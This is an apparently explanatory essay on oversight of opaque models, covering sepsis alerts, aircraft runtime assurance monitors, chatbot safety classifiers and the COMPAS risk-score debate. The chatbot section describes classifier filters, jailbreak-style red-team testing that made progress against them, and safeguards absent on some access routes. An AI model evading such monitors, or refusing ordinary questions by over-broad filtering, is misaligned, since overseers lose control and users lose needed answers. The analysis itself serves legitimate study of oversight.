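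American hospitals adopted a well-known opaque model for predicting sepsis with much less evidence. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hospitals can set it to alert staff when the score passes a threshold. The first version was a regression model, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, so it was opaque mainly because Epic kept it secret.

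Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model's area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, was 0.63. Random scoring would give 0.5, and Epic's own figures were well above 0.63. The model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. By these figures, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

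Part of the gap came from how success was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a team member says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients.

Doctors and nurses checked the alerts too, since they decided what to do about each one. They could dismiss a false alarm, but the model didn't prompt them to look again at the patients it had missed. MASAI's radiologists read every mammogram, including those with a score of 1, so they had a chance to catch both false alarms and missed cancers.

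Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. It still produced many false alarms, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

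The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied widely. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. In a statement quoted by the journalist Anuja Vaidya, Epic advises customers to test such models locally. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the old one.

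Even these better scores may overstate the model's accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt staff to order them. Unlike a hurricane forecast, an alert can therefore affect the outcome it is meant to predict. The study also did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

### Do explanations help the checker?

People checking a model's output might notice when it was wrong if they could see why the model reached it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant assessed nine real cases of acute respiratory failure in an online survey, judging whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.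 The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague.

Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which highlights the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the biased models, the heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, and the researchers expected participants to see at once that something was wrong.

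| What participants saw | Change from 73% accuracy without AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The biased models did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heatmaps did little to limit that harm. Jabbour said the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on over-reliance. Participants were answering a survey, and might take more care with a real patient, or less, because a hospital ward has more distractions.

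Later evidence on experts is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second gain was not statistically significant. It could also have come from looking at the scans again, because everyone went through the stages in the same order.

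The review judged only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, to be at low risk of bias. In the most rigorous of them, researchers randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see one of three kinds of explanation. One group saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. This group scored higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction than the other two groups, one of which saw explanations from LIME. But someone who trusts a model more may be slower to notice its mistakes, so trust is a poor measure of how well an explanation helps a checker.

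*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) tested how members of the public interpret radiology reports. Here, by contrast, seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction moved people towards the right answer on tasks where they had also been wrong. The researchers think the explanations made people reflect on their own decisions. This might work for text that a reader can check against the explanation, but explanations didn't help clinicians in Jabbour's experiment, where the model's mistake was meant to be obvious.

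### When review adds accuracy

Whether human review improves accuracy depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many they introduce. For a model that gives yes/no answers,

change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × s

where e is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and s is the share of right answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. Review then adds 2.5 percentage points, but all of that disappears if the reviewer also spoils 2.6% of the right answers. The more accurate the model, the fewer right answers a reviewer can afford to spoil. Forecasters ran into this problem in the eastern Pacific, where they would have done better to copy DeepMind's tracks.

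In PRAIM's AI group, the model tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women with these results, of whom 20 had cancer. By the formula, this review made the results less accurate, because it corrected 20 errors and introduced 1,885. But a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary appointment, so the review may still be worthwhile. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. Neither calculation includes tumours that both the model and the radiologists missed.

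The model was more productive as a check on the radiologists. They accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about one cancer for every three women recalled, compared with one in 95 when radiologists overruled a "normal" tag. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

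The timing of the model's advice may explain some of the difference between these results and Jabbour's. PRAIM's radiologists had to commit to an assessment before an alert appeared, and MASAI's radiologists read the images before they switched on the marks. Jabbour's participants received the prediction together with the case, so it could shape their first impression. None of these studies varied the timing alone, so this is only a plausible explanation.

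Advance notice could also make a reviewer less careful. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. The tagged images may have been easier to read, but Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may trigger automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. Going along with a normal tag would reduce false alarms, which lowers s, but it would also make radiologists less likely to find a cancer the model had missed, which lowers c.

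A hospital can't easily measure c from its routine work, because an error that nobody corrects looks like a correct result until the patient falls ill. Jabbour and colleagues could measure how reviewers responded to errors because they had planted the errors.

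## Automatic safeguards around an aircraft controller and a chatbot

The controls around a flight computer and a popular chatbot have to be automatic, because the flight computer issues new commands many times a second and the chatbot answers more requests than any staff could read. In a screening programme, by contrast, a radiologist can read every mammogram. For some aircraft functions, engineers can build a monitor simple enough to prove correct. Chatbot developers have no such monitor and use other opaque models as filters.

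### A monitor with a plan B

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, a design that lets an unverified controller fly the aircraft until one of its commands would make a disaster unavoidable. Here, that controller was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network.

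The best-known version is the Simplex architecture.

1. The primary controller, such as a neural network, outputs a command.
2. A monitor calculates the state (position, speed, heading and so on) that the aircraft would reach by following this command for a short time step.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the aircraft out of danger from that state, the command goes through unchanged.
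4. Otherwise the backup controller's command replaces it.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives this as a formula. In slightly simpler notation,

u = u_p if N(x, u_p) ∈ S, and u = u_b otherwise

where x is the current state, u_p is the primary controller's command, N(x, u_p) is the predicted next state, u_b is the backup's command and S is the safe set, the states from which the backup can always recover.

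The safe set excludes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet but failure is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but certainly will. A car moving at v metres per second that can brake at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so when it is d metres from the wall, it is in the safe set only if v² ≤ 2ad.

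Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall, travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It is in the safe set because it could stop in 40 m. The primary controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second. That would leave the car 39.75 m from the wall at 21 m/s, and it would then need 44.1 m to stop. The monitor rejects the command, and the car brakes while it is still 50 m from the wall.

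### The condition to prove

Engineers have to prove that every state in S satisfies the safety limits and that the backup, once it takes over in S, keeps the aircraft there:

if x(t₀) ∈ S, then x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

Mathematicians call this forward invariance. Given this condition, an aircraft that starts in S never leaves it, because at each step the aircraft follows either a command whose predicted result lies in S or the backup, which keeps it in S. This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so a larger network is no harder to make safe than a small one, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

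The proof depends on the monitor's model of the aircraft. If the real aircraft responds differently from the model, or the sensors report the wrong position, the guarantee may fail. Engineers can allow for a range of errors by making S smaller, but the backup will then take over more often. The proof also covers only the limits that engineers specified. A monitor designed only to keep two aircraft 30 m apart will not prevent either from hitting a mountain. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. If a network's commands constantly triggered the backup, the aircraft would be safe but would never complete its task.

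For an aircraft with many state variables, calculating all of S in advance may be impractical. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends with the vehicle in a condition it can safely maintain, such as a holding circle for an aeroplane or a standstill for a ground vehicle. Simulating further ahead reveals more ways to recover but makes the result more sensitive to errors in the model.

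The backup can be opaque too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) have the monitor test each proposed escape plan during operation and fall back on the last plan that passed. In their case study with groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

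Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related design on a modified F-16. Their filter blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly between them. The backup's share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe set. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the filter enforced limits on altitude, acceleration and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A human pilot, not a neural network, supplied the commands in all these tests.

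Flight tests alone could not establish the safety that aviation requires. If 14 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence). In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it occurs no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A convincing safety case therefore depends on the proof, and flight tests are needed to show that the proof's assumptions hold in a real aircraft.

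### Steering along a runway

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) recounts NASA flights between 2006 and 2008 that used neural networks in the control loop. The networks kept adjusting themselves during flight. When the control surfaces had faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations. In 2009, NASA began a new project that put more emphasis on verifying such controllers.

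Ordinary software verification does not suit neural networks. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains why using DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. DO-178C requires developers to show that a program meets its requirements and contains no unintended functions. They test every requirement, then look for code that no test has run. Almost any test will run all of a neural network's code, which is generic arithmetic, but the network's behaviour depends on learned numbers that nobody can trace to a requirement.

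Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated runtime assurance on a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. A similar network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. It uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. Boeing required its own taxiing network to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

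In the Collins design, three monitors estimate the aircraft's position without the network. One uses GPS, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up measured accelerations. A selector picks the monitor with the smallest estimated error. If that monitor's position estimate shows the aircraft drifting too far, the system slows or halts it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

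To test the system with a bad network, the team trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They also ran a network trained only on afternoon images at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The team chose these distribution shifts itself, but the monitors measured the aircraft's position, so they did not need to detect unfamiliar light.

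Cofer worries that the monitors and the backup may be no simpler to verify than the network. A monitor accurate enough to detect a drift of 1.5 m is also nearly accurate enough to steer by, which weakens the case for using the network at all. The design helps most when checking a result is much easier than producing it.

### Proving properties of the network itself

Some networks are small enough for a computer to prove facts about them directly. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Each network takes a few numbers, such as the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

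In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that could check such networks. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 internal units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to try one by one. Reluplex adapts the simplex algorithm for linear programming (unrelated to the Simplex architecture) and splits the problem into cases only when necessary.

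To check a property, the program searches for an input that breaks it. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the specified range, which no number of ordinary tests could establish. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that the networks they tested never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. For other properties, the program ran out of time or found an input that broke them.

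A successful proof covered only a single piece of advice. It did not show that a sequence of turns would prevent a collision, which also depends on how both aircraft move. The method is hard to apply to the taxiing network because that network takes images as input, and nobody has a formula that defines which grids of pixels show a runway.

### What the regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications prepare for AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA classes advanced automation with little or no human involvement as a separate, higher level.

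In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the evidence required should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. It adds that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their work may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This is the same logic as runtime assurance, applied to tools rather than flight controllers. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the human's role has to be realistic in abnormal conditions.

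The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in use, as NASA's did. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, describes how to bound the behaviour of unmanned aircraft with monitors and backups. Cofer says the standard's developers wanted the FAA to accept such monitors as sufficient, so that operators could improve a network without recertifying the whole vehicle.

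### Filters on a chatbot's traffic

Language model developers also put automatic checks around opaque models. They usually use a classifier, a separate model that scores text for signs of misuse, such as a request for help with a biological weapon. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* describes an input classifier, which examines the user's request, and an output classifier, which examines the reply. If a score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange or redirects it.

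The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. An early prototype of its safeguard withstood thousands of hours of attempts to defeat it but refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an updated version blocked over 95% of 10,000 artificial test requests written to extract harmful answers, and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at 23.7%.

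*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both compute and refusals by screening in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Screening took about 40 times less compute than running a full-sized classifier on everything, and the refusal rate on live traffic fell to 0.05%. Part of the saving comes from reading the main model's internal activity (see "A readable copy of part of a language model").

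Anthropic can measure refusals on live traffic, but it can measure detection only on requests it already knows to be harmful, because harmful requests that the filter misses go uncounted. The 95% figure therefore depends on how closely the test requests resemble those of real attackers.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 4,000 harmless ones, so nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

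| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 4,000 | about 4,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 995,900 | about 995,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of some 4,095 flags are right, or 2.3%. In general,

share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. When p is tiny, the result depends mostly on f. Cutting f to 0.05% reduces the wrong flags to about 500 and raises the share of right ones to 16%. Improving d from 95% to 100% would hardly change it.

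Closing the account behind every flagged request would punish about 42 innocent users for each guilty one. Sending flagged requests to a second classifier makes more sense, because harmful requests are far more common among them than in all traffic. If the second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 harmful requests and 16 harmless ones, so 85% of its flags would be correct. It would also let through five more harmful requests. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one may well trigger both classifiers.

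### Harm without a measurable boundary

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, comes closest to the Simplex design. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the system told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside partner tested the safeguards with single requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none. However, in a brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way of defeating the safeguards.

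The weaker model takes over when a check fails, as an aircraft's backup controller does. But the backup controller is proven to keep the aircraft in the safe set, while the weaker model is safer only because it can give an attacker less help. The weaker model is also just as opaque as the model it replaces.

The larger difference is what the checks measure. An aircraft's distance from the ground is a number, so engineers can specify a limit. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why nobody can set a comparable limit for biology questions. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A drug researcher and a poisoner could send the same request, so even a perfect reading of the text would not always reveal which of them wrote it.

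Anthropic therefore wrote rules describing allowed and restricted content, trained the classifier on examples that followed them, and added a safety margin of probably harmless requests that the system still diverts. At launch the margin covered almost all of biology, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed it, which cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous content but gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change weakened protection, or by how much.

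Aircraft engineers use safety margins too, but they can calculate how many metres to allow for a given sensor error. A classifier's margin depends on judgement about what might be dangerous, and because the classifier is opaque, no one can prove where its boundary lies.

### A safeguard on only one route

In the Simplex architecture, every command passes through the monitor because it sits between the controller and the control surfaces. A chatbot's safeguards, by contrast, may apply to only some of the ways people reach the model. For example, Anthropic offers selected security organisations Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

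The difference can also confuse people who test a model. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good studied 151,872 answers from seven AI services before the November midterm elections (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR; Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. For Claude, the figure was about one in three.

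Anthropic replied that the researchers had done part of the work through its programming interface, which lets other software send requests directly to Claude, and that some safeguards may not have been active there. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the nonprofit said it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. If Anthropic is right, the study overstates the errors that visitors to Anthropic's website see, but users of other companies' apps built on Claude may lack the protection. The website's safeguards did little for these questions if the nonprofit is right.

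Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms. This test measured only how often the models looked for current information, and a model can search and still give a wrong answer, so the result doesn't establish the update's conclusion that users consistently get current information.

### Declining to answer

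A control can act on how uncertain an output is instead of judging whether it is dangerous. When the uncertainty is too high, the system can give no answer (abstention) or pass the case to a person or another system (deferral). A lender might defer borderline applications, for example. Both methods need a reliable measure of uncertainty, but a network's own confidence score may be high even on an input unlike anything in its training data.

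Conformal prediction is a way to get such a measure from any model, however opaque. For the taxiing network it could work like this.

1. Engineers collect 99 images that played no part in training and measure the aircraft's true distance from the centreline in each.
2. They run the network on these images and sort its errors from smallest to largest. Suppose the 90th is 0.4 m.
3. For each new image, the system reports the network's estimate plus or minus 0.4 m.

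If the network estimates that the aircraft is 1.2 m right of the centreline, the range runs from 0.8 m to 1.6 m. Part of that range exceeds Boeing's 1.5 m limit, so the system could slow the aircraft down instead of relying on the estimate.

The range is guaranteed to contain the true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the engineers chose, here 10%. With n test images, they use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α) in the sorted list, rounded up. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means the new image is as likely as any of the 99 to occupy a particular place in the order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

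Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If all 99 images were taken in the morning, the guarantee does not cover afternoon images. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 90% of images are clear and 10% have glare, ranges that are right for 98% of the clear images and 18% of those with glare still meet the 90% guarantee, although they are nearly useless in glare.

Very small error rates also require too many test images to be practical. The position (n + 1)(1 − α) can't exceed n, so engineers need at least 1/α − 1 images. For an error rate of one in a billion, they would need 999,999,999. A proof about the safe set doesn't require such a sample because it is based on the physics of the aircraft.

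*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the method to warn test pilots of approaching danger. Real flights near an aircraft's limits are risky and scarce, so the researchers calibrated their monitor on simulated flights. The guarantee therefore holds for real flights only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the aircraft, which is least certain near those limits.

Exchangeability is even harder to defend for a chatbot's filter. People who want harmful answers change their requests when the old ones stop working, so last month's traffic is a poor sample of next month's. Abstaining also does more harm than it does on a taxiway, where a halted aircraft loses a few minutes. When a chatbot declines a question about a lab result, the person asking may go without an answer they needed.

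## A secret criminal risk score explained from outside

COMPAS is a risk score that judges in American courts consult when deciding on bail or a sentence. Its owner keeps the formula secret, and defendants can't put controls around it the way a company can put filters around its chatbot. Journalists and researchers had only the scores to study, so they fitted global surrogates to them to learn how COMPAS treats black and white defendants. They have disagreed since 2016 about what those surrogates show.

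### A score that defendants cannot check

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Experts at Northpointe (now equivant) designed it from surveys and criminological theory, not by machine learning. A questionnaire collects 137 items from the defendant's answers and criminal records. The software gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of recidivism (committing a new crime), of violent recidivism and of failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

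The news organisation ProPublica reported that courts use such scores at every stage from setting bond onwards. Eric Loomis challenged their use in sentencing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on his case in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the ruling bars judges from using the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It allows them to treat the score as one factor in choosing an alternative to prison or setting the terms of probation. The court also required written warnings with each score, including that the owner treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The law professor Brandon Garrett has pointed out the irony that the judge is supposed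 to decide how much the score should count but understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula but called the specific calculations proprietary. Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down, but without those calculations he could not show that the mistake had changed his score.

### ProPublica's surrogate

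ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, and matched them with court records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the surrogate it fitted to 6,172 of these defendants. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total z into a probability, here the probability of a medium or high score:

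P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −1.526 + 0.477 (if black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.221 (if female) + 0.269 × prior offences + 0.686 (if the person reoffended within two years) + smaller or rarer terms

For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend, z is −1.526, which gives an 18% probability of a higher score. For a black man with the same details, the probability is 26%. ProPublica's widely quoted finding that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after allowing for other factors, comes from this comparison. The percentage depends on the kind of defendant. If both men had ten prior offences, the probabilities would be 76% for the white man and 84% for the black man, making the black man only 10% more likely to get a higher score.

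ProPublica's model gives more weight to whether a person reoffended over the next two years than to race. COMPAS cannot have used this information, because it calculated the score before those two years had passed. ProPublica had good reason to include it, to allow for different rates of reoffending. But its weight can only come from a correlation between later offences and facts that COMPAS does use, and the weight for race could come from the same kind of correlation.

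### Matching a score with the wrong input

Suppose a secret risk score is 6 for everyone under 25 and 2 for everyone else. A county has 100 defendants from two groups, one much younger than the other.

| | Under 25 (score 6) | 25 or over (score 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 |
| Group B | 5 | 45 |

A surrogate that ignores age and gives everyone in group A a 6 and everyone in group B a 2 will match the secret score for 90 of the 100 people. Someone reading the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the secret score uses group membership.

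If the researchers know everyone's age, they could detect the mistake from the other ten people. A surrogate fitted to both inputs would match all 100 scores by using age and giving no weight to the group. The wrong input is therefore most likely to mislead researchers when the right one is missing or too coarse.

ProPublica's regression sorted people into only three age bands. To see the effect, suppose another secret score depends only on age, giving 19-year-olds a score of 8 and 24-year-olds a score of 6. Group A has 30 people aged 19 and 10 aged 24, and group B has 10 aged 19 and 30 aged 24. The average score is 7.5 in group A and 6.5 in group B. If the data record everyone's age only as under 25, the best-fitting surrogate adds a point for belonging to group A.

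### The curve for age

Black defendants in Broward County had a median age of 27 at assessment, compared with 33 for white defendants. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to isolate the effect of age on the score. They started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the score as a weighted sum that only age and age at first arrest can lower.

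1. They plotted the raw scores, which the software later converts to the scale of 1 to 10, against age.
2. At each age, the lowest score should belong to someone with no criminal history and no other risk factors, whose first arrest was the current one. The bottom edge of the plot should therefore show the contribution of age alone.
3. A weighted sum would make that edge a straight line, but it was curved. For general recidivism it fell by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.033 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that.
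4. They subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained several learning programs to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race hardly helped. The most accurate program's typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506.

Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account. In their view, ProPublica attributed part of the effect of age to race because it grouped ages into bands.

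The evidence for the curve is good. Northpointe replied that the guide's formula was an informal description that did not cover transformations of the variables, which is consistent with a curve. The conclusion about race is less secure. The researchers lacked all 12 questionnaire items on work and education and all 10 on substance abuse, and they could not explain most of the remainder. If some of those items are proxies for race, the analysis could have attributed their effect to criminal history, which also correlates with race. The researchers found the same problem of correlated inputs in ProPublica's work. They acknowledge that they cannot verify their hypotheses.

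Rudin, Wang and Coker also had to revise one result. They had found that the COMPAS score barely depended on criminal history, but they had counted charges, and Northpointe told them that COMPAS counts arrests. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), they report that the relationship was somewhat clearer when they counted arrests.

### Error rates need no surrogate

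ProPublica's other main finding compares scores with whether people later reoffended, so it holds whatever the formula is. Here, "reoffended" means arrested again within two years, and "flagged" means given a medium or high score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended | 28.0% | 47.7% |
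| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffended, among all | 51.4% | 39.4% |

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says that misspecified regressions and misread error rates led to a false conclusion of racial bias. Three criminologists also attacked the analysis, in Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp's *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Northpointe's defenders can point to the third row, where a flag means much the same for both groups. ProPublica denied having neglected the difference in reoffending rates.

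Both sides' figures can be correct because they are linked by arithmetic:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders who are flagged. If two groups have the same v and s but different p, their false positive rates must differ unless the flags are never wrong. Rewriting the formula can't remove this difference without making v or s unequal.

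Rudin and colleagues showed that a rule based only on age can produce such a gap. The rule predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else, and its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, roughly half the gap for COMPAS. They also cite a simple model using age and the number of prior offences whose error rates were as unequal as those of COMPAS. Unequal error rates are therefore not evidence that a score uses race. But a person whom a judge detains because of a mistaken flag is no better off if the flag was based on age, so ProPublica's complaint holds even if its surrogate was wrong. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova made a related point in a commentary, citing studies of a healthcare algorithm and of face analysis in which simple statistics calculated from outside the system had revealed obvious unfairness.

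*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a processing mistake had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's two-year outcome data. This inflates the figures in the last two rows of the table but not the first two, which are calculated separately for reoffenders and other people. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns more generally that data sets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors.

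### Must every surrogate mislead?

Rudin argues from cases like this one that a surrogate that matched the original model everywhere could replace it. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs, and its readers don't know which. If the two models agree on 90% of inputs, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

The first part suits COMPAS, since a perfect public copy would do the same job and defendants could check it. No readable surrogate is likely to match a large neural network perfectly, so only the second part is likely to apply to such models. Someone who can run the original model on new inputs can measure the disagreement for each type of case and find out where the surrogate fails, but the researchers who studied COMPAS from outside could not run it.

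In another respect, Rudin's 90% overstates how well surrogates explain a model, because it counts only matching outputs. The group-based surrogate in the example above gave the right score for 90 people but the wrong reason for all 100. Rudin makes this point separately and proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were more likely to get higher scores than similar white defendants is a fair summary in this sense, apart from the problem with the age bands, but readers are mistaken if they take it as a description of the formula.

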